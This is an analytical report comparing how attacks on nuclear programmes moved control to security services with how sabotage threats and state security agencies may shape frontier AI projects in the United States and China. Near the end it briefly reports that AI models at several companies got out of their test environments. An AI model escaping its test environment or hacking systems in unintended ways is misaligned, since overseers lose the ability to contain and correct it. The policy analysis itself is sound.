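Iran's programme has come under attack far more often than Iraq's had by 1990. Stuxnet, malware that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at the Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four Iranian scientists.

The Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, a civilian agency founded in 1973, has operational control of the country's civilian programme, according to NTI's *Atomic Energy Organization of Iran (AEOI)*. Weapons research was always separate. The defence ministry ran it until 2003 under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a physicist and Guards officer. A security body already controlled the weapons work years before Stuxnet, so neither that attack nor later ones can explain why.

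In November 2010 a bomb wounded Fereydoun Abbasi, another physicist. Three months later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad made him head of the atomic agency. Abbasi had joined the Guards after the revolution and taken part in operations during the war with Iraq, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*.

His appointment, apparently a Guards takeover in response to the killings, lasted only until 2013, when President Hassan Rouhani replaced him with Ali Akbar Salehi, a civilian with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had held the post before. The next president, Ebrahim Raisi, chose Mohammad Eslami, who had spent part of his career in the defence industry. Changes in the kind of person who led the agency followed presidential elections more closely than sabotage.

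Control of security moved to the Guards, though accounts differ about when. Alma Research and Education Center's *IRGC Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps aka Sepah or Pasdaran* (2024), an Israeli report, dates the change to 2005 and says that the Guards have supervised the nuclear project as well as secured it. If supervising means deciding what the programme does, that claim is hard to reconcile with the 2015 nuclear agreement. Rouhani's government agreed to remove about two-thirds of Iran's installed centrifuges and nearly all its enriched uranium, and Guards commanders publicly criticised the deal.

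A better-documented change came in 2021. On 11 April an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and Guards commanders blamed Rouhani's government for letting foreign agents in. According to the Critical Threats Project, part of a conservative think tank in Washington, the Supreme National Security Council had transferred responsibility for nuclear security from the Intelligence Ministry to the Guards by early May. The president and ministers sit on the council with military chiefs.

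The Guards probably already handled part of the nuclear programme's security. The Middle East Institute's *Iran's IRGC reshuffle and its security implications* describes them as responsible for protecting the programme from foreign espionage. Atalayar's *Nuclear Corps Command is a step towards further secrecy*, an opinion article, says the Guards and the Intelligence Ministry blamed each other for the security failures, which suggests they had shared the work.

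Even so, this is the clearest case of an attack causing a transfer in any of the five programmes. The transfer came within weeks of the explosion and addressed the failure that the explosion had exposed. The Guards had wanted the job, and the Critical Threats Project thinks they used the sabotage to get it.

The Guards did no better at first. On 23 June 2021 drones hit a factory that made centrifuge parts. The Guards' deputy commander claimed that his men had thwarted the attack, although satellite images showed considerable damage. His colleagues had talked a great deal about foreign infiltration in April, when the ministry was responsible for preventing it, but now they largely stopped.

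The Guards kept the job despite this failure. In March 2022 Iranian media announced a new nuclear command under the Guards' intelligence arm, with orders to protect sites from sabotage and scientists from assassination, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran forms special security unit to protect nuclear scientists, facilities* (2022). The command soon began to investigate too. Public Post's *IRGC forms nuclear command center* reports that it joined Guards intelligence in arresting people accused of planning sabotage at the Fordow enrichment plant. It is less clear who vets the atomic agency's employees, because Iranian state bodies have their own security offices, which traditionally work with the Intelligence Ministry.

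### Who decides what Iran's programme is for

The attacks also led Iran to enrich uranium to higher levels, but largely through civilian institutions. After assassins killed Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, parliament passed a law over Rouhani's objections ordering the atomic agency to enrich uranium to 20%. Days after the Natanz explosion of April 2021, Iran began enriching to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The Guards' commanders, the president and the Supreme Leader all had a say in such decisions, but outsiders don't know how much influence each had.

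Officers who guard nuclear sites can still use the position to speak publicly about national policy, though this is unusual. In April 2024 Ahmad Haghtalab, the Revolutionary Guards general in charge of nuclear security, warned that Iran might revise its nuclear doctrine if Israel attacked its nuclear sites.

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025. Its military named 11 senior nuclear scientists it had killed, including Abbasi, and the United States bombed the main enrichment sites. Iran's parliament then passed a law requiring the Supreme National Security Council to approve any visit by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The law gave military chiefs a formal say over inspections, which Iran's atomic agency and foreign ministry had mostly handled. But civilians still negotiated with the IAEA. In September 2025, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi signed an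 agreement with it on new inspections, which Iran later renounced.

The war of 2026 probably gave the Guards more influence over the programme's purpose than their years of guarding it had. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who had the final say on whether Iran would build a bomb, and the Guards helped install his successor. The Guards do not appear to have formally taken over the atomic agency, and the June memorandum with the United States still ruled out nuclear weapons.

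The agency may matter less now, however. In November 2025 Araghchi said that Iran was no longer enriching uranium at any site because of the bombing. The most valuable part of what was left was the stock of 60% enriched uranium, which the IAEA estimated at about 440 kilograms when the 2025 strikes began. Iran needs the agency's engineers every day to run centrifuges, but it mostly needs guards for buried uranium, so for now whoever controls the programme's security comes close to deciding what the programme is for.

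In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer warned that an attack might unite Iran's leaders in favour of building a bomb. At the time, Iran could make the material for a bomb, but its leaders seemed to disagree about whether to build one. An advanced programme also gives powerful people a financial and career interest in rebuilding it after an attack. Iran has not announced a decision to build a weapon, but this is only mildly reassuring because Iraq didn't announce one either.

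### The American and Soviet bombs

The founders of the American nuclear project believed they were racing Germany, though the project was never bombed. A government committee of scientists oversaw the first research from 1939, and by 1941 the Office of Scientific Research and Development, a civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush, ran the work. Bush wanted to bring in the Army. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt approved a plan for Army engineers to build the production plants, and General Leslie Groves took command in September. By May 1943 the Army had also taken over the research contracts.

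The Army took over in 1942 partly because the job had become much bigger. Fear of Germany doesn't explain the timing by itself, since it was already strong in 1940 and 1941, when civilians ran the work. Bush's agency contracted with university laboratories and had never built a factory, while the Army's engineers were building camps and munitions plants all over the country. The Army could also hide the cost in its enormous budget. By the end of 1945 the project had spent about $1.9 billion, more than four-fifths of it on Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, which designed the bombs.

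The project's scale is hard to separate completely from the fear of Germany. Without that fear, Roosevelt is unlikely to have paid for such large factories in the middle of a war, and the research might have stayed in universities for years.

Groves controlled the project's security and much of its purpose, though the president kept the decision to use the bomb. Groves's control was also limited inside the laboratory. The original plan was to make the Los Alamos scientists Army officers, but several physicists objected, and the scientists remained civilians employed by the University of California. In July 1943 Groves ordered his security staff to clear the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, despite their worries about his left-wing connections, because Groves thought the project could not do without him.

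By the end of 1944 Allied investigators had learned that Germany was far from building a bomb, but the US Army kept control of the American project. A new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, took over in January 1947, after many of the project's scientists had campaigned against a bill that would have given military officers a larger role. The Army lost control while relations with the Soviet Union were getting worse, which suggests that foreign threats alone did not decide who ran the bomb project.

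In the Soviet Union the threat and the reorganisation came much closer together. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Joseph Stalin's government created a Special Committee to build an atomic bomb, chaired by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the political police. Stalin had already put Beria in charge of the uranium work in December 1944, in place of Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister. At that point it consisted mainly of a small Moscow laboratory under the physicist Igor Kurchatov. The bombing of Hiroshima made the project urgent and enormous, and gave Beria far greater powers.

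Beria had prisoners to dig uranium and build the plants, and spies to supply American designs against which he could check his scientists' work. No scientific academy could match these resources. He controlled the project's security and, subject to Stalin, set its aims. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa, a member of the committee, wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score. Kapitsa soon left the committee, while Kurchatov stayed and directed the science.

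The army's high command had no seat on the committee, so the political police gained more than the generals did. But the police lost the project after Stalin died. Beria's colleagues arrested him in June 1953 and moved the bomb work to a new industrial ministry while the Soviet Union was still racing the United States to build hydrogen bombs.

China's project shows that a military man can run a nuclear programme without bullying its scientists. In 1955, after the United States had threatened China with nuclear weapons, Mao Zedong decided to build a bomb. Nie Rongzhen, a marshal of the Chinese army, directed the work. Hymans, in Hibbs's summary, credits him with organisational genius and with giving capable professionals the freedom to do their work. Like Kamel, Nie had the ruler's backing and controlled a weapons programme, but he seems to have been much better at listening to the scientists.

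### India's civilian scientists

India had good reasons to give soldiers a larger role in its nuclear programme. It lost a border war to China in 1962, China tested a nuclear bomb two years later, and by the 1980s Pakistan was close to having one. Canada and the United States cut back nuclear trade with India after its first test in 1974, and the United States imposed broader sanctions after the tests of 1998.

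Civilian scientists kept control of India's nuclear programme throughout, although China's bomb helped to change its purpose. The Department of Atomic Energy, which the physicist Homi Bhabha led from 1954, answered directly to the prime minister. Within weeks of China's test, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri allowed Bhabha to begin studying nuclear explosives.

Soldiers dug the shaft for the 1974 test and guarded the site. By most accounts, the defence minister heard about the explosion only afterwards. In 1998 the scientists at the test site wore army uniforms so that they would look like soldiers in American satellite images.

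The research organisation of India's defence ministry made the conventional explosives that set off the 1974 device, and from the 1980s it helped turn the device into a weapon that aircraft and missiles could carry. India therefore partly fits the tendency for weapons work to end up with people who make weapons, though these were mostly civilian engineers.

One likely reason is that Indian politicians had kept generals out of policy since independence, and Pakistan's coups gave them a reason to continue. The sanctions probably helped the scientists too. When foreign suppliers stopped selling reactor fuel and parts, anyone who could make substitutes became more valuable. In Iran's oil trade, similar shortages favoured the Guards, who had the ports and front companies, but in India the civilian department had the necessary skills.

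India's officers gained a formal nuclear role only in 2003, when the government created a military command to manage the weapons and a council under the prime minister to decide on their use. The 1999 war with Pakistan may have sped up this change, but by then India also had weapons ready for the armed forces and needed to train people to launch them.

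## How sabotage threats could bring AI projects under military control

The most advanced AI systems are trained in huge data centres that satellites can easily spot, so a hostile state could attack them much as Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think states could deter one another by threatening such attacks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which supplies training data.

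Sabotage threats might also change who runs AI projects. A project is under military control if a defence or intelligence body decides who works on it, which models it trains and who may use them, but not if the military only guards the site.

### Who would threaten whom, and when

Hendrycks and colleagues worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might invent weapons that no one could counter, including ones that disarmed its nuclear rivals. If that state lost control of its AI, everyone else would be in danger too. Either way, rivals would have reason to disable the project before it was finished. The United States and China would be the main states threatening such sabotage, mostly against each other. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that a country with a weak AI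 industry, such as Russia, might even prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

The clearest trigger for sabotage is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human help. Ordinary AI services would not be targets. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

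The attacks would escalate from spying to covert interference with training, then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then to physical strikes, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, but Iran has already bombed data centres around the Middle East, according to Jason Rathje, a former Pentagon official quoted in AlterNet's *Ex-Pentagon official warns of national security risks from industry Trump won't regulate*.

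Sabotage deterrence works only while both sides remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in 1972 for a similar reason. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose building the centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose this. They picture the government using emergency powers to send AI chips to a desert compound, which China could watch by satellite. They think China would not wait for the project to succeed, and they expect extreme escalation to be the typical result.

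Hendrycks and colleagues also reject security strict enough to keep out a superpower. They write that Chinese citizens make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and that many of their colleagues would have trouble getting a security clearance. Forcing all these people out would send talent abroad, and moving the rest to an isolated site would make an attack more likely. They would settle for protection against well-funded terrorists and employees who might leak a model. They prefer light regulation to nationalisation.

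Even so, they want the government to help companies vet applicants, warn them about people whom other developers have fired as security risks, and test models' safeguards. Their plan also depends on governments agreeing on which projects are too dangerous to run. The US government cannot credibly promise a rival that no American company will start an intelligence recursion unless it can stop companies from starting one. So even if sabotage deterrence works as intended, it requires some state control over training.

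### The critics and the reply

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned that mutual threats could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr added that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would justify an attack.

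In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual. A country could move towards superintelligence in steps too small to provoke a response, and could deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a rival could miss a real breakthrough or sabotage harmless work by mistake.

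David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) doubts that sabotage would stop a determined state. He notes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that Stuxnet probably hit only 11% of the centrifuges it could have affected, and that developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved version. In war games he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

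Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that most of these dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They wrote that sabotage deterrence does not depend on retaliation, or even on knowing who carried out an attack, because the sabotage disables the project. They expect recursive self-improvement by AI to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. If a state fortified its project and refused all demands for openness, its rivals would have ample proof of hostile intentions.

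They also argue that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to find out how destructive it would have to be. This is a good answer to the critics, but the uncertainty also strengthens the security services, because someone has to guess which training run will provoke an attack, and intelligence officers have the best information for that.

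Some of the critics' alternatives would give the armed forces even more to do. Wildeford and Delaney sketch a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, fortifies its AI projects and hides their progress, though they call it risky. Mazarr would combine pledges not to attack with dispersed, hidden and actively defended data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of threats. Companies could spread out their data centres or add spare capacity themselves, but the armed forces would have to handle retaliation and missile defence.

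In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets artificial superintelligence (ASI). If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%.

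Military control doesn't depend on the last step, because Delaney expects Washington to take a more active role if China resorts to sabotage. Based on the first two figures, the chance of serious sabotage is 42%. There is about a 17% chance (0.42 × 0.4) that the United States would keep going under attack, and the armed forces would probably gain the most authority in that scenario. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they show that sabotage could fail to deter the United States and still bring the government into AI projects.

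### From guards to command

A government could take control in stages, though not necessarily in this order.

| Step | What a threat adds | Who gains authority | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting data centres | An attacker that private guards can't stop | Police and cyber agencies, or the military if missiles are a risk | Mostly, but moving a site is expensive |
| Vetting staff | Fear of spies and saboteurs | Counter-intelligence officers | The rules can be, but staff who left may not return |
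| Secrecy rules | A reason to hide details that would help an attacker | The agency that decides what is secret | With difficulty, since outsiders can't judge whether the secrecy is still needed |
| Approval of training and release | The risk that a training run provokes an attack | A regulator or the defence ministry | By law, if legislators can see how officials use the power |
| Military funding | Protection that costs more than investors will pay | Defence officials who write the contracts | Easily at first, less so once a company depends on the money |
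| Direct command | The argument that companies are too slow or careless in an emergency | Defence or intelligence chiefs | Yes, but only if political leaders insist |

An agency that grants security clearances for a project helps decide who does the research, which can give it real power over the project well before anyone discusses a takeover.

Approval of training matters more, because a company and its country face different risks. Suppose a training run would earn a company $10 billion but has a one in ten chance of provoking an attack. The attack would cost the company $30 billion and the rest of the country $200 billion. The company's expected loss is $3 billion, so it goes ahead. The country's expected loss, including the company's, is $23 billion, so the government would want a veto. A civilian regulator could hold that veto, but it would rely on intelligence agencies to estimate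 the chance of an attack.

Military funding becomes more attractive if a company has to build underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this takes three to five times as long as ordinary construction, so a data centre that would take 18 months above ground would take four and a half to seven and a half years underground. Few private investors would wait that long, especially since newer chips would come out in the meantime, but a defence ministry might.

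A defence agency that clears an AI project's staff, approves the training and decides who gets access already controls the project, even if it doesn't command it directly and shareholders still own the company. A government could also own the project outright but put civilians in charge. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) examines direct US government control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans in all intellectual work. That control could be civilian or military.

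### What companies cannot do for themselves

Companies can hire guards and fix weak software, but they cannot shoot down missiles or spy on a foreign intelligence service. Hendrycks and colleagues note that security agencies know a lot about how rivals break into computer systems but seldom share it with private firms. Employment law also limits the background checks companies can run. To defend against a state attacker, companies therefore need help from people with access to secret intelligence, who can attach conditions to that help.

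The consultants Edouard and Jeremie Harris, who advise the US government, spent a year studying the problem and concluded that fairly cheap attacks could put leading data centres out of action for months, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security. If so, security officials would have a strong claim to a say in where and how companies build the replacements. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the consultants' report, also covers staff, the chain of command, ownership and funding.

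Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds it unclear whether one government project would be more secure than several private ones. A single project would have fewer computer systems to defend, but not necessarily fewer parts overall. The government could also help several companies protect themselves.

Once officials are supervising a project, secrecy makes it harder to remove them. They can say that an attack is likely without publishing the evidence, then credit their own precautions if none comes or ask for more powers if one does. They may also be able to classify the report on what went wrong. Iran's Revolutionary Guards kept responsibility for nuclear security after drones hit a centrifuge factory on their watch. A legislature with security-cleared members and its own investigators could catch some of this, but it would have to know what information to request.

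### Obstacles to a takeover

The Manhattan Project was a government programme from the start, while private investors pay for most AI development. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, list this difference in funding among the main differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A government that took over an AI company would have to replace the investors' money. More than a billion people use AI, and the government would also have to keep the service running for the company's users or explain why it had stopped.

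But a government could take control of only the most powerful models. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish destabilising projects from everyday AI services, and officials could do the same. A company would keep selling its older models while a defence agency controlled the newest. Investors might object because they are paying for the newest model in the hope of selling it, but the government could buy it instead.

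Staff could also resist by leaving. No agency can force a researcher to have good ideas, and foreign researchers could take theirs home. This is a serious obstacle to military control while people do most of the research, but it would be a much smaller one during an intelligence recursion, when AI systems would do the work and a company could manage with far fewer researchers. Staff would therefore have the least bargaining power when a sabotage threat was most likely.

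Fear of a rival can also lead a government to leave companies alone. Abecassis suggests that officials may let private firms race ahead because they worry that interfering would make the country lose its lead. That fear might keep the government out of training decisions for years, but it would be a poor reason to refuse the companies protection.

A civilian agency could do most of the guarding. The US Department of Energy has long overseen the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and it runs the Genesis Mission, an AI research programme that the White House likens to the Manhattan Project (Szewczyk and Mechling, *A National AI Platform Takes Shape*, 2025). The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes a body to coordinate threat assessment and emergency response across agencies, and such a body would not require a military takeover. Desch's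 research also suggests that a foreign threat can strengthen civilian leaders, who could order the army to defend a data centre without letting it decide what happens inside.

A civilian agency would still need the military for air defence and the intelligence services for warnings. It could remain in charge if elected leaders backed it, as Indian prime ministers backed their civilian nuclear scientists.

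### Would state control help restraint?

If the United States and China wanted to limit AI development, state control might make an agreement easier. Delaney notes that many private companies make the key decisions about AI in the United States. China could not rely on an American promise unless the US government could make all of these companies keep it. A government in charge of the leading project could make such a promise, and China would know whom to blame if the project broke it.

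Secrecy would make the same promise harder to check. A commenter defending sabotage deterrence under Wildeford and Delaney's essay warns that "heavily securitized projects" would be harder for rivals to watch. Delaney suggests that anyone who wants sabotage deterrence to work should not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity. A rival that can't see into a project might assume the worst and attack it, or might use missiles because its hackers can't get in.

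Military sites can be inspected. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical from the outside, by measuring the neutrons each gave off. No comparable measurement can yet show whether an AI system is dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that an AI could inspect a project's code on site and report only whether it complied, so that the owners could keep their secrets, but both sides would have to trust the AI inspector.

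Hendrycks and colleagues also think states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but MIRI finds this circular. A state would have to know which project to threaten before it could demand an inspection, and it might need an inspection to find that out.

Military control of AI projects helps restraint because it puts the state in charge, but much of the harm it does comes from secrecy. A civilian ministry could also sign an agreement and enforce it on companies, with less secrecy than an army. Restraint is therefore a reason for government authority over AI projects, but only weakly supports giving that authority to military officers.

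Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a government-led project on other grounds, but proposes that a coalition of democracies run it under an arrangement with a time limit. The limit would make the arrangement easier to reverse, but only if someone outside the project had the power to enforce it. More government attention might not be safer in itself. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* argues that a US government highly alert to AI could produce the best outcomes, but that the worst ones are close by.

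### A military project attracts threats

Military control can also come before the threat of sabotage and help cause it. Forethought tentatively opposes merging Western AGI work into one project, mainly because that would concentrate power. It also lists the risk that a merged project would provoke larger and earlier attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues object to a desert compound for AI research for much the same reason. A rival would find it harder to believe a project was commercial if generals ran it.

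Each side's precautions could then make the other more afraid. If China threatened an American AI project and the Pentagon responded by fortifying and classifying it, Chinese analysts who agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja would see this as proof of hostile intentions and recommend stronger threats. Those threats would give the Pentagon a reason to tighten its control over the project further.

This makes it hard to tell what caused what. If the projects under military control were also the ones that rivals threatened most, the threats might have led to the control or followed from it. Armed forces also want powerful AI for their own purposes, such as cyberattacks, so they might seek control of a project that nobody had threatened.

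The order of events would help separate these explanations, as it does for the Iranian and Soviet nuclear programmes. Iran's nuclear security changed hands just after an attack, whereas Beria already ran the Soviet bomb project before Hiroshima. If a defence ministry controlled an AI project before any rival threatened it, the threat could at most explain why the ministry's powers grew.

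## How far security agencies control AI work in the United States and China

Security agencies in the United States and China gained authority over AI work in 2025 and 2026, but officials seldom gave foreign sabotage as the reason. The US government worried more about models that can break into computer systems, and both governments wanted AI for their armed forces. Only powers that officials created in response to foreign sabotage or theft support the argument that foreign threats strengthen security services.

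Several of the American measures involve the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and is led by a serving general or admiral.

| American measure | Date | Does it bind companies? | Who gains authority | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contracts | From mid-2025 | Yes, once signed | Defense Department, over its own use of AI | Military demand |
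| "Supply-chain risk" label for Anthropic | February 2026 | Yes, for defence contractors, but a court has blocked one version | Defense Department | Dispute over terms of use |
| Executive order on AI security | 2 June 2026 | No | NSA and civilian agencies | Models' hacking abilities |
| Restriction on Anthropic's models | June 2026 | Apparently | Civilian officials, it seems | Models' hacking abilities |
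| Request to limit OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | No | Two White House offices | "Security concerns" |
| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | No | Company boards and outside auditors | Accidents by AI agents, dangerous capabilities |
| AI task force | 4 October 2026 | No | Director of national intelligence | AI policy in general |
| Pause in code-breaking research | Autumn 2026 | No, but rules may follow | NSA | Dangerous capabilities, fear of Chinese theft |

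### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

The Defense Department first gained influence over AI companies as a customer. In mid-2025 it awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into all AI contracts, including existing ones, within 180 days, according to TechYes' *Anthropic dod pentagon lawsuit supply chain risk injunction*. Under such a clause, the military can use a model for anything the law allows, even if the company that made it objects.

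Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which kill without a human taking part in the decision. *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, in The Week, reports that the Pentagon would not accept limits from a private contractor. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, in a move to stop doing business with the company and make its own suppliers do the same. Hegseth also reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies to supply what national defence needs. That would have come much closer to military control, because officials would have decided what Anthropic had to provide.

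The dispute that led to the supply-chain risk label was over what an American customer could do with an American product, so it is poor evidence that foreign threats bring AI under military control. The Pentagon's formal justification was protection against sabotage, since one of the laws behind the label defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system.

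Anthropic sued in March over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the label that month and blocked it permanently in August. She ruled that the government had violated the Constitution and the law by punishing Anthropic mainly for criticising the government's views, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). But the Pentagon had applied a second label under a different law, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend that one while it considered the case (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)). After Lin's August ruling, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, insisted that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk.

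The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI made its own deal within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). MeriTalk reported that by June the Pentagon was about two-thirds of the way through replacing Anthropic's technology.

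Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April the NSA was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Defense One (2026) reported that the agency had negotiated its own exceptions with the company. The Pentagon could take its business elsewhere and create problems for Anthropic, but it did not get the company to drop its two limits, and the NSA, one of the Pentagon's own agencies, still wanted the product. A customer in that position has considerable control over how it uses AI but little influence on what the company trains for everyone else.

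### Who reviews a model before its release

Testing of AI models before release began under a civilian agency. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the US government, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was to lead the tests (GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

President Trump gave security agencies a larger role in Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order directed the Treasury, the NSA, the Defense Department and several civilian agencies to write a voluntary framework for AI companies by 1 August. The order encourages developers to give the government, and some operators of critical infrastructure such as power grids, access to advanced models for 30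 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The framework covers only models that score high enough on a classified test of hacking ability. The NSA and its partner agencies run the test and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raises concerns about this power. Developers can ask in advance whether a model is likely to qualify, but they may never learn its test results.

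The executive order binds federal agencies but leaves companies free to refuse. However, the framework is confidential, so outsiders cannot check how voluntary it is in practice. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

In June, before the framework was in place, the government imposed a restriction that led Anthropic to suspend some of its models. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director, both civilians, asking them to lift what they called a ban. They argued that it kept the best tools from people who find and fix software flaws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported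 on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. OpenAI released the model publicly in July, after a short delay.

These officials were civilians, and they were worried about what the models could do. But the NSA may have had more influence than the public documents suggest. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than was publicly known and occasionally delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several. If so, companies in effect need the government's approval to release their strongest models, although no law requires it.

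VandeHei does not name the models or explain whether the NSA decides on their release or advises the people who do. Intelligence agencies advise most regulators of dangerous technology, but the power to refuse a release would give the NSA control over who may use the models.

### The accord and the task force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for all AI) gives the security agencies no role. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies that train and deploy advanced models should monitor them for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor then checks the controls, and an independent committee of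 the company's board receives all the reports.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Reuters reported on 3 December that the six companies had agreed to have their internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the month.

The accord is largely a response to accidents. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that models had got out of test environments, and the accord includes a request that companies make sure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Such accidents might have given the government a reason to send in security officials, but it left the problem with the companies' boards.

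Five days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy. Clayton leads a new "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The role takes him well beyond intelligence into broad questions of domestic technology and economic policy, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies.

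Clayton is a civilian lawyer who used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Leading a task force does not give him the power to order companies to act. His appointment still moves AI policy towards the intelligence agencies, because he both hears from the companies and coordinates the agencies that test their models. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced the choice. If so, the appointment partly reflected a role the NSA already had.

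### The NSA and code-breaking research

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets with mathematical problems that no one can solve in a reasonable time. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately with unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of that mathematics and reported them to the government. The companies have not broken the encryption, but VandeHei reports that they think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

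The NSA asked AI companies to stop their code-breaking work. Anthropic's has been on hold since October, Google's nearly stopped in November, and OpenAI has also paused its work, according to a Reuters story carried in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei is less sure that every company complied.

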